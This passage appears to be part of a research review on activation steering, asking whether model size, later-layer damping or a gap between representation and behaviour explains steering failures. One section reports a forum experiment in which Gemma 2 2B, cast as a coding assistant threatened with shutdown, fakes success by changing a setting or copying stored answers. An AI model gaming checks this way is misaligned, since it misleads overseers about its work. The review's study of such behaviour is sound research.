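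Continued searching also raises the risk of a false positive, which defenders of the method explanation tend to overlook. Testing 32 layers, 14 strengths and two choices of position gives 896 settings. With a 5% significance threshold, about 45 of them would appear to work by chance even if none did. A success found after a long search should therefore count only if the researchers chose the setting on one set of prompts and confirmed it on another.

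## Model scale: whether larger models close the gap

The models in the failed experiments had 4 to 20 billion parameters, so one could argue that a larger model would have responded to steering. This argument could rest on any of three claims about size, which lead to different predictions.

The clarity claim is that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, with less overlap between a concept's direction and the model's other representations. If so, probes should score higher in larger models, and steering should change behaviour more for the same level of side effects.

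The connection claim is that larger models' answers depend more on the concepts the models represent. If so, steering should again become easier with size, and the behavioural gap should narrow even without intervention.

The damping claim is that the later layers of larger models counteract an outside push, which would make steering harder.

If damping were the main effect of size, small models should have been the easiest to steer, so only clarity and connection could explain why steering failed in them. The effects could also cancel out, so size could matter even if steering has the same effect in small and large models. Studying how models behave without steering helps to separate the claims, because damping only affects models that are being steered.

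A later layer receives only the sum h + αv, so it has no direct sign that a vector was added. It can damp the push only if something about the sum is unusual, such as its length or a conflict with what the other tokens encode. Later layers would therefore not damp a push that reproduced a natural difference at every token.

### Whether larger models represent concepts more cleanly

The Pythia models are useful for comparing model sizes because EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained them all on the same text in the same order. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports tests on five of them, using 23 of its category pairs, such as Europe and Asia.

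| Parameters | Layers | Mean of the best lens accuracies | Concepts with lens accuracy above 0.1 | Mean steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 12 | 0.055 | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 24 | 0.075 | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 0.087 | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 0.111 | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 0.118 | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

The paper calls a concept steerable if its lens accuracy exceeds 0.1, so the rise from five to nine steerable concepts means that more concepts can be read, not that steering succeeds on more of them. The count levels off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which may reflect the amount of training data rather than a limit on what larger models can do. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter for the smallest model in the table and 43 for the largest.

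The mean steering effect rises from 0.011 to 0.037, which the paper describes as a 3.4-fold increase. But the 410-million-parameter model already reached 0.038, and a 17-fold increase in size from there did not raise the effect. The effect follows the number of layers more closely than the number of parameters, since the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million one and also steered less well. With only five models, this pattern could be chance. It could also come from the method, because the paper's main tests take each concept's largest effect at any layer, and a deeper model has more layers to choose from.

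Lens accuracy may also be higher in larger models only because they answer more prompts correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, the lens found the correct token for 47% to 95% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, depending on the type of prompt, and for at most 17% of those it got wrong. Lens accuracy would therefore rise with scale even if larger models represented the facts they recall no more cleanly than smaller models do.

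Model size also made little difference to which concepts steered best. Lens accuracy in Qwen 2.5 1.5B predicted steering effects in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.85. So a concept that is hard to steer in a small model will probably be among the harder ones in a model several times larger, at least when the target is a single word.

One theoretical reason to expect cleaner representations in larger models is that random directions overlap less in higher dimensions. The typical cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for the smallest Pythia model in the table (768 dimensions) and 0.016 for the largest (4,096). Steering along one concept's direction should therefore disturb other concepts less, unless the larger model uses the extra dimensions to store more concepts. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating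 activations within a plane, attributes a loss of accuracy at some angles to interference between features and describes smaller models as more susceptible to it. This is an explanation, not a measurement of interference at different model sizes.

Direct measurements give mixed results. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed directions for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how well these directions separated Reddit posts expressing each concern from a baseline. Among the seven models without post-training, Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the two smallest, had the best average separation.

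*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) combined probes from all layers to detect hallucinations, harmful content and false statements. On one truthfulness benchmark, the detector outperformed GPT-4o prompted to judge the same texts when it used Llama 3.3 70B but not when it used Llama 3.1 8B, which fits the clarity claim. However, on every hallucination benchmark, the best detector on Llama 3.1 8B outperformed the best on the slightly larger Gemma 2 9B, so the model family matters too.

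### Whether larger models act more on what they represent

In the Pythia tests, the correlation between a concept's lens accuracy and its steering effect rose from 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.86 in the two largest. Reading and control may become more closely linked as models get larger. The increase could also be a statistical effect, because the smallest model had few concepts with any real signal, and noise would largely determine how the rest ranked.

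*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), a study of moral choices, allows a comparison without steering. Eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters played a person choosing between a good, a middling and a selfish action. In one case, the person could return all, half or none of €30 credited by mistake. The prompt also described an earlier, unrelated good, neutral or bad act by the same person.

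The reported figures imply that, compared with a neutral history, a good one raised the probability of the good action by about 3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and by at least 7 in Gemma 2 9B. The larger model's choices therefore seem to depend more on the history, although the 9B estimate is imprecise.

OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, doesn't show the same increase. The difference between good and bad histories was 0.1 points in the 1B model. In the 7B model, a good history raised the probability by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. Yet the 7B model's activations distinguished good from neutral histories with an AUROC of 0.68.

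This task may be a poor test of the connection claim, because the history is irrelevant to the choice. A more capable model might represent the history clearly and rightly ignore it. A better test would use a concept that should affect the answer, such as whether the question can be answered.

### Whether larger models resist a push

The most direct evidence that steering weakens with size comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models towards and away from refusing dangerous requests. For each layer, they added the mean difference between refusing and complying at every token, then measured the change in the probability of the refusing answer. They summarised the largest effects with the curve

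y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives an effect of 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. With three adjustable numbers, it can fit almost any three points that fall and then level off, so it says little about other sizes.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models may "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it, but their results do not fit this explanation well. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the network, which leaves roughly 19 layers after that point in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. The effect fell by more than half when the number of remaining layers rose from 19 to 24, but hardly changed when that number doubled to 48.

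The way the researchers measured the effect may explain part of the fall. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. If the larger models were more certain of their answers, an equally strong influence would change the probability less. The researchers also did not vary the steering strength, and they list stronger steering and steering at several layers as next steps.

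The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a test that varied the steering strength. The author steered models towards a wrong answer to a factual question and measured the damage with five simple Python problems. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The evidence on the larger models is thin, because the author tried further questions only on the three smaller ones.

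Damping is only one possible explanation for that result. A larger model may have learned the fact in more contexts, so more of its activations support the correct answer and one vector is less likely to override them all. That would make the model harder to steer toward a false answer without making it resistant to steering in general.

#### Recovering from off-topic steering

A model could also counteract steering through the text it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, testing Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. They asked each model to explain something, such as how to organise a closet, while steering it with an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature, such as one for culinary terms. They steered every generated token and set the strength for each feature so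 that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100, compared with averages of 88 to 92 for unsteered answers.

A judge model counted a recovery when a response openly restarted, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and the last attempt scored higher than the first. Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 3.8% of its steered responses and the other four models in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart, so the steering caused the restarts.

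McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. AE Studio, the company behind the study, calls the link with size preliminary in its summary, *Endogenous Steering Resistance*. Gemma 2 27B is over three times as large as Llama 3.1 8B, but both recovered in less than 1% of responses. The two Llama models come from different releases, so even comparing them does not separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

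Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, so the model does not need to detect the steering itself. When researchers copied the start of an off-topic response into Llama 3.3 70B without steering it, the model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded without steering, but only about half did with it. Continued steering therefore made recovery less likely.

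McKenzie and colleagues kept steering the model after the restart and scored how well its text stayed on topic. The score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after on-topic text from an unsteered run and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having on-topic text to continue from accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that helps the model resist the steering.

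Part of the recovery depends on identifiable features. Twenty-six autoencoder features responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting similar random features to zero did not reduce it.

Training can also change how often a model restarts without changing its size. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but each restart was no more likely to improve the answer. The extra restarts may therefore be a learned verbal habit.

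Open recovery is too rare to explain the earlier steering failures. In the models closest in size to those where steering failed, it occurred in fewer than 1% of responses. Even the 70B model openly recovered in only 4% of responses, and its first attempts scored an average of 26 out of 100, so the steering had worked. Silent recovery could be more common, since McKenzie and colleagues counted only open restarts. They cite 2023 work in which later layers compensated when researchers removed an earlier one, and a 2025 study by Lindsey in which models could sometimes detect changes to their activations.

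### Small models that steer well

Several experiments show that small models can be steered, contrary to what the scale explanation assumes. La Cava and Tagarelli computed the mean difference in activations between prompts with good and neutral histories. They scaled this difference to about 10% of the typical length of an activation, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations in prompts with a neutral history. The probability of the good action shifted by a statistically significant amount in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and steering direction. The largest increase was 17.1 percentage points, in Gemma 2 2B.

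A direction built from good events with no moral content had a smaller effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons, so this was not a general effect of pushing the model towards something pleasant. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%, about as much as with random directions.

The effect of steering also did not simply track how the models responded to the written histories. In Gemma 2 2B, steering raised the probability of the good action by about 14 percentage points more than a good history in the prompt did. A small model can thus respond strongly to a direction even if it makes little use of the corresponding information in text.

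Qwen 2.5 7B gave a less clear result. Steering multiplied the odds of the intended choice by more than 11 but moved the average probability by less than 3 points, which can happen when the probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.

Yu and colleagues also steered models successfully, but all 14 of their models had at least 7 billion parameters. They steered the models towards each of the five moral concerns and measured how strongly the models endorsed statements in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the ratings changed almost in proportion to the steering strength. The task was fairly easy for steering because the statements concerned the same values as the directions. The researchers had also chosen which layers to steer based on how regularly the ratings responded.

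In a 2026 post on an online forum, an independent experimenter reported a larger change in behaviour. In the test, Gemma 2 2B played a coding assistant that had failed seven times, faced shutdown if it failed again, and could fake success by changing a setting. It cheated in 26% of runs without steering, 44% when steered towards calm and confidence, and 4% when steered the opposite way. With 50 runs in each condition, the fall to 4% is clear, but the rise to 44% could be chance.

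The direction had a different effect in a second scenario, where the model could copy a stored answer. Steering towards calm and confidence reduced cheating from 46% to 8%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. The language model that assigned the labels agreed only moderately with a second judge, and nobody appears to have replicated the experiment.

The same experimenter also trained probes to distinguish cheating from honest responses. Removing the probes' directions from the activations did not consistently reduce cheating. Both tests used the same 2B model, so model size cannot explain why one direction changed the behaviour and another did not.

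The models in the medical experiments were also not too small to steer in general, since both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B responded to moral steering. Scale could still explain the failures if small models connect simple concepts to behaviour but not complex ones. Failure would then depend on the size of the model relative to the task. Choosing between three actions is much easier than avoiding an error in a long medical argument, so successful moral steering would not be strong evidence that a model can be steered away from reasoning errors.

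### Very large models

Steering also works in models several times larger. Yu and colleagues included two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Only two of their 70 combinations failed the test for a regular response, so at least eight of the ten involving these models passed. Chen and colleagues' steering of tool calls, described earlier, also worked in Llama 3.1 70B.

Evidence also comes from commercial models. Beaglehole and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which researchers at Anthropic changed activations related to the Golden Gate Bridge and Claude's responses began to focus on the bridge. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes a 2026 study in which Sofroniew and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's behaviour by steering along them.

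These results show that steering can work in large commercial models. They cannot show how steering changes with size, because Anthropic does not publish its models' parameter counts. They also do not show whether concepts that failed in small models, such as the difference between paper and realised losses, would control behaviour in a large one, since the successes were with bridges and emotions.

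Outside researchers cannot settle this with ordinary access to a closed model. They can prompt it and find errors in its answers, but they cannot tell whether its activations contained the right information. That would require training a probe on the activations, and they cannot do this, nor can they steer the activations, patch them or erase a concept. Running the closed model's text through an open model doesn't help, because a probe would then measure the open model's representation of the text. Outsiders therefore depend on developers for evidence about closed models and can run the full set of tests only on open ones.

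### What else changes with size

Differences between small and large models can look like effects of size when they have another cause, such as depth. Llama 2 has 32 layers at 7B parameters and 80 at 70B, so steering one layer affects a smaller share of the network in the larger model.

Activation vectors also get longer as models get wider. If the individual entries stay about the same size, doubling the number of dimensions makes the vector about 41% longer. Steering therefore seems to get harder with size unless researchers scale the steering vector to the activations, as La Cava and Tagarelli did.

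Training data often differs too, especially between model families and releases. Even in Pythia, where the data is the same, the larger models were trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Comparing models at the same size could produce different results from comparing them at the same ratio of data to parameters.

Post-training can have a larger effect than any size difference reported here. Yu and colleagues measured how much a given relative push changed each model's questionnaire ratings before and after post-training. Post-training increased this change from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B, but reduced it by a factor of about two to four in the four Qwen models. Comparing a small Qwen model with a large Llama model could therefore show a large difference even if size had no effect.

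Model families also differ in whether the direction of a steering vector matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From? (2026)* reports a test of vectors that make a model perform a particular word task. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82, while four others of the same length had effects of 0.09 or less. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, but three vectors built for comparison had slightly larger effects, of 0.61 to 0.67. A successful result in that Qwen model would therefore be weak evidence about the intended concept unless the experimenter also tested other directions.

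Researchers also differ in how thoroughly they tune the intervention. Beaglehole and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each concept and model, so a difference between two models could partly reflect how well they chose the strengths. For Gemma 2 27B, McKenzie and colleagues tested two layers and kept the one with more recoveries, which makes its low recovery rate more convincing. Large models also take more compute to run, and the forum test on false answers left them out of its later questions to save time. If researchers try fewer settings on large models, those models will seem harder to steer than they are.

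## A general separation: whether models hold information their actions do not use

Some gaps might remain even in a very large model steered with a well-chosen vector, because the model's behaviour does not depend on the concept. This claim has three possible versions, which lead to different predictions.

The architectural version of this claim is that the design of transformers separates what a model represents from what it does. If so, that separation should appear for every concept in every transformer, and no training should remove it.

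One possible explanation for the separation is that learning to predict the next token leaves many representations unconnected to behaviour. If so, gaps between what a model represents and how it acts should be common in models trained this way, and a different kind of training should narrow them.

The separation may hold only for some concepts. If so, researchers should find some concepts in a model whose directions control its behaviour and others whose directions do not.

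Directions for moral concerns and for abstention control behaviour in ordinary transformers, as described above, which contradicts the architectural version of the general separation claim. The architecture may still make gaps between representation and action possible, because later layers don't have to use or delete what earlier layers added to the residual stream. Other architectures might behave differently, but the lens results on Mamba and RWKV don't show whether they do, because nobody steered those models.

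### Why training might leave information unused

The training version rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Next-token training rewards a model for correct output, not for using every variable that a probe could decode.
2. Activations therefore carry by-products, meaning information that the rest of the computation does not use.
3. Steering along a by-product does nothing.

If all three are true, a readable concept can fail to control behaviour no matter how large the model is or how well the experimenter steers it.

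The first premise follows from the quantity that a model minimises in pretraining:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, so L depends on the activations only through the predicted probabilities. If later layers do not use a direction v, moving the activations slightly along v leaves L unchanged. Training then creates little pressure to connect v to the output or to remove the information stored along v.

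However, training does reward using a variable whenever that improves prediction. The premise therefore leads us to expect gaps mainly for concepts that don't help predict the training text. Whether a country exists may be one of them, because a text that mentions the capital of an invented country probably goes on to name that capital. Chat models also go through post-training, which rewards helpful replies rather than likely ones, so the first premise covers only part of their training.

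There is good evidence that models can hold readable information they do not use. Phrase boundaries could be read from BERT's representations, but BERT barely used them to predict words. Probes also recovered much of the information in geometric sketches from networks with random weights. But it is hard to show that a particular piece of information is an unused by-product. The model can retrieve it through attention at later tokens, so information that doesn't affect the next token may affect one fifty tokens later. A model may also store a concept in several directions and use only one of them.

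The third premise holds only if the direction contains nothing the model uses and the push stays within the normal range of activations. Directions computed from examples usually mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. The premise also can't be reversed, because steering may fail just because it was done poorly.

The argument shows how gaps could arise in a model of any size, but not how common they are.

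### Invented entities in Gemma 2 2B

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this separation directly. They asked Gemma 2 2B Instruct about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe on the last prompt token distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, tested on one held-out question at a time. A single attention head did equally well, and one neuron classified 88% of the questions correctly. Yet when asked about 100 invented entities, Gemma made up an answer about 70% of the time.

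The probe may have detected how familiar a name was. The length of the name's input embedding, which is available before the model does any computation, was enough to classify 83% of questions correctly. The attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal tracks how much the model has learned about an entity, which seems right. If so, refusing is not always the correct response to the signal, since a model may be able to name the capital of an obscure country.

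They steered Gemma with the mean difference and with two directions built by hand from rows of the output matrix. Each row promotes one token. The first direction, for detection, is the average row for cautious openings ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") minus the average row for confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). The second, for refusal, is the average row for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus the average row for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

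| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding the mean difference between the two groups | Fewer refusals |
| Adding the hand-picked detection direction in layers 20 to 25 | Made-up answers fell from about 70% to 40%; no refusals on 50 real questions |
| Amplifying an autoencoder feature for unknown names up to 50 times | No change in refusals; two correct answers lost |
| Removing the 500 most informative neurons at layer 15 | No change |

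These results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The hand-picked direction separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of about 1 and also removed over 40% of the made-up answers without causing false refusals, so it was readable and gave partial control. The mean difference failed as a control because it steered the wrong way, but a direction that was only a by-product would have had no effect.

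Gemma's ordinary behaviour also seems to depend on whether an entity is real. In a later test, it refused 40% of questions about entities with obviously invented names and none of the 55 questions about real ones. Galeone and colleagues also report that Gemma invented more answers when they switched off the attention heads that carry the known-entity signal. This result is better evidence that Gemma uses the signal than it is for their interpretation, that detecting differs from intervening.

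### What the angle between two directions means

The paper's main evidence for separation is geometric. The hand-picked detection direction and the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The cosines in Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B were also between 0.12 and 0.20. In Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 afterwards. Galeone and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent uncertainty and to produce refusals largely independently, and that pretraining fixes this geometry. They call the separation an architectural regularity, but they explain it by saying that pretraining rewards next-token prediction, which supports attributing it to training rather than architecture.

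A small cosine is weak evidence of separation, because random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. The cosine between these two directions is 0.12, about six times as large.

Two directions can also be nearly perpendicular and still serve the same function. The hand-picked detection direction and the mean difference both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, but their cosine was only 0.11. A cosine of 0.12 is therefore not enough to show that detecting and refusing are separate abilities. The sentiment directions that Sadeghi and Becker transferred into Gemma also steered it well, although they were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own.

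The choice of words may explain why the cosine was so similar across models. "I" counts positively in both hand-picked directions, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. Suppose that all the rows have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. Each shared word then contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the inner product, with a minus sign for "It". The directions have lengths √0.4 and √0.5, so

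cosine = (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11

This figure is rough because real rows are not exactly perpendicular, but it is close to the 0.12 the researchers measured. They used the same words in every model, so they would get a similar cosine even if the models connected detection to refusal in quite different ways. They also compared the mean difference with the refusal direction, which avoids the shared words, and found a cosine of −0.06, but they did this only in Gemma 2 2B.

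The match before and after instruction tuning mainly shows that tuning barely changed those rows of the output matrix. Tuning did change the activations a great deal, which the cosine could not show. In the base model, real entities scored 23.2 units higher than invented ones along the detection direction, an axis related to cautious answers. After tuning, invented entities scored 49.8 units higher than real ones.

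#### Llama's refusals

Llama 3.2 1B had the same geometry, with a cosine of 0.20, yet refused every question about an invented entity. The cosine therefore doesn't determine whether a model acts on what it detects. Galeone and colleagues call the contrast between Gemma and Llama a double dissociation, which psychologists use to argue that two abilities are separate. It requires one case with only the first ability and another with only the second. Llama is not the second case, because its activations also distinguished real and invented entities, and it could hardly have refused only the invented ones otherwise. The researchers accept that some signal must influence its refusals by a route their directions do not capture.

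They also deny that the cosine can predict how steerable a behaviour is, partly because detection involves a whole class of directions. They propose checking whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. Gemma's refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This check is more useful than the cosine, but a direction can steer well despite detecting poorly, as Gemma's mean differences for truthfulness and sentiment showed earlier.

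#### Output format as a comparison

Galeone and colleagues used output format as a contrasting case. When asked to answer simple sums in JSON, a structured text format, Gemma always put the answer inside a marked code block. The researchers took the output-matrix row for an opening brace, subtracted the row for the code-block marker, and added the result at layers 20 to 25. At a strength of 3.5, every answer was valid JSON without the marker, and the sums were still correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect. Projecting activations onto the same direction also showed whether Gemma would use the marker.

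One direction both detects and controls here, but this result isn't directly comparable with the one for invented entities. Late in the network, projecting an activation onto the difference between two output rows nearly gives the difference between the scores of the two tokens. The detector therefore measures the choice Gemma is about to make, and steering changes the same scores. For invented entities, the detector measured a property of the question, and several steps could lie between that property and a refusal. A comparable test would have detected whether Gemma was about to refuse.

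Even for format, the mean difference between answers with and without the marker was nearly perpendicular to the hand-picked direction. The apparent alignment between reading and steering comes from using the same vector for both.

#### Copying the entity's name

Galeone and colleagues suggest that the detection signal fails to produce refusals because a stronger process copies the entity's name into the output. For the Norlandia question, the logit lens at the last layer gave "Nor" a probability of about 99%. The rest of the activation was typically about 12 times as large as the part along the detection direction, and removing that part hardly changed the prediction.

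These figures do not show that the signal is too weak. For a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, the rest of the activation would be about 48 times as large as the part along it, so the detection direction carries an unusually large share of the activation. The rest of the activation dominates even more strongly for real entities. A reply that begins with "Nor" could go on to say that Norlandia is fictional, so copying the name does not force Gemma to make up an answer. Removing the signal at the last layer cannot show whether earlier layers had already used it.

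#### Rotating the direction by 15 degrees

To bridge the gap, Galeone and colleagues rotated the hand-picked detection direction part of the way towards refusal:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥

where d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to d_detect, scaled to length 1. They chose θ = 15° and tested the result at strength 15 on 115 new questions.

| Questions | Number | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
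|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, with obviously made-up names | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Invented, with plausible names or dates | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Real and well known | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Real but obscure | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real but invented-sounding | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

The improvement is large, and only one question about a real entity drew a new refusal. It isn't clear that the rotation caused the improvement, because the test did not include the unrotated direction. In an earlier comparison on 20 invented entities, Gemma refused 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction, 90% at 15 degrees and 80% at 90 degrees. The difference between 85% and 90% is one question, so the detection direction might have produced most of the improvement without any rotation.

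Similar vectors also steered the two other small models, each tested on 15 invented entities. Refusals rose from 40% to 93% in Qwen, and steering Llama in the opposite direction made it invent answers to 80% of the questions it had refused. The same intervention did not work well on Gemma 2 9B. This fits the claim that larger models dampen the effect of steering, but the paper gives no figures for Gemma 2 9B and does not report a search for a better setting.

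The study finds a behavioural gap in Gemma 2 2B and a mean difference that steers the model poorly, but it does not show that the model's actions are separate from its knowledge of which entities exist.

### Where the opposite pattern is more common

If a general separation existed, experiments should find many concepts that researchers can decode but not steer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports almost none. The study tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 short tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. It used function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Each task's vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them.

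Steering counted as successful if the steered model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. A task counted as decodable if, at the best layer, the logit lens placed the right answer among its top ten tokens for more than 10% of questions. The table shows the number of task-model combinations.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

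The experimenter had expected the lens to find answers where steering failed, but the reverse was more common. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens found it for at most 5.6% of countries.

The three exceptions conflict with the paper's statement that steering accuracy matched or exceeded lens accuracy in every case. Two involve reversing the sentiment of a phrase, which the paper scored by whether the lens favoured the right polarity. Random guessing between two polarities would normally pass a 10% threshold, so these two may not be real cases of decoding without control.

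However, the table is weak evidence against a separation. Steering failed in only four of the 72 cases, so at most four could have been decodable but not steerable, and three of them were. The choice of tasks explains much of the low failure rate, because the models could already do most of the tasks to some extent. Across tasks, accuracy without steering or examples correlated with steering success at 0.72 to 0.87.

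#### Two meanings of "decodable"

Galeone and colleagues and the function-vector study also use "decodable" to mean different things. Galeone and colleagues trained a probe to detect a property of the question, which the model need never mention. The function-vector study used the logit lens to look for the word that the model should say next. When that word is among the top ten candidates, the model is close to acting on it, so we should expect steering towards it to be easier. A model can easily pass the probe test and fail the lens test, since its activations may show that Norlandia is unfamiliar even when the lens ranks "fictional" far from the top.

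The lens and the function vector also concern different information. The vector encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", while the lens tests for the answer, such as "Paris", which later layers may still have to compute. A more direct comparison would test whether a probe can identify the task the model is doing. It probably can, because the function vector is the difference between activations with and without that task's examples.

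A stronger decoder, a small neural network trained to predict the answers from the activations, recovered answers in five of the ten cases that had been steerable but not decodable. The experimenter tested the network on new inputs and compared it with a control trained on shuffled answers, much like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. In Gemma's instruction-tuned version, a word's first letter was among the network's top ten guesses 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the shuffled control and 8% for the logit lens.

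For the colours of objects, the network scored 82% to 88%, but the control scored 88% to 99%, because a decoder can do well just by listing common colours. Five cases could not be decoded by any method tested, though this may reflect the limits of the decoders.

Whether decodable information can be used for steering therefore depends on how decoding is defined. Tasks are nearly always steerable when the logit lens can find the next word, but some properties of the input that a trained probe can detect are hard to steer.

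### A small part of the activations that drives reasoning

A middle position is that models use only some forms of a representation, and only for some behaviours. The best evidence for it comes from an Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). In neuroscience, a global workspace is a proposed small store of information that many brain processes can use. The study looks for something similar in Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

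Gurnee and colleagues searched for directions that tend to make the model say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change to the vector h at layer ℓ and token t changes the last layer's vector at the same or a later token t′. It is an average over positions and a thousand texts, so it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than one prompt. Multiplying J_ℓ by the output matrix gives one direction per word. The ordinary logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves vectors unchanged.

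At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. I will call this the workspace part.

To test the workspace's role, the researchers computed a vector for each concept from prompts asking about it, and split the vector into its workspace part and the rest. The workspace part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the workspace part of the chosen concept's vector for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainders.

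Part of this difference comes from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. A test of unspoken reasoning is more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider without naming it. Swapping the workspace direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated this kind of test on 90 prompts, with concept vectors built from average activations. Swapping the workspace parts, which held about 10% to 15% of the variance, produced the answer that matched the new concept in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainders. When they swapped the remainders but held the concept's workspace activity at its original level, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the workspace.

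Gurnee and colleagues' result could explain why a good concept vector sometimes steers poorly. The part of the vector with most of the influence has 6.5% of the squared length, or about a quarter of the length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25). Pushing along the whole vector would therefore put only about a quarter of the push's length into that part, while the rest would add side effects. In such a case, the model does use the concept, and steering fails because the chosen direction is wrong. The result therefore supports both the wrong-direction explanation and the idea that much readable information has little influence.

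#### One concept in four tasks

Another experiment shows that a representation can influence one behaviour but not another. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or check whether the passage switched language partway through. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable from the workspace in all four tasks.

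They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the question. The model named French as the language and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

A probe for the language would have succeeded in all four tasks, while a steering experiment would have succeeded in only two. Still, the model clearly used the language when it continued in Spanish, but without relying on the workspace representation in the question. It could have identified the language from the passage itself, which the swap left unchanged.

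A test on line lengths avoids that problem, because the researchers made the swap at every token. When asked how many characters a line contained, the model answered in line with the swap. When it continued the text, the swap did not affect where it broke lines, and the workspace had contained no numbers even before the swap. The model must have tracked the length in some other form.

The researchers also removed the ten most active workspace directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were nearly unaffected. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because the written text partly replaced the workspace. A similar effect may explain why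 the grid-world agent's gap was smaller after reasoning.

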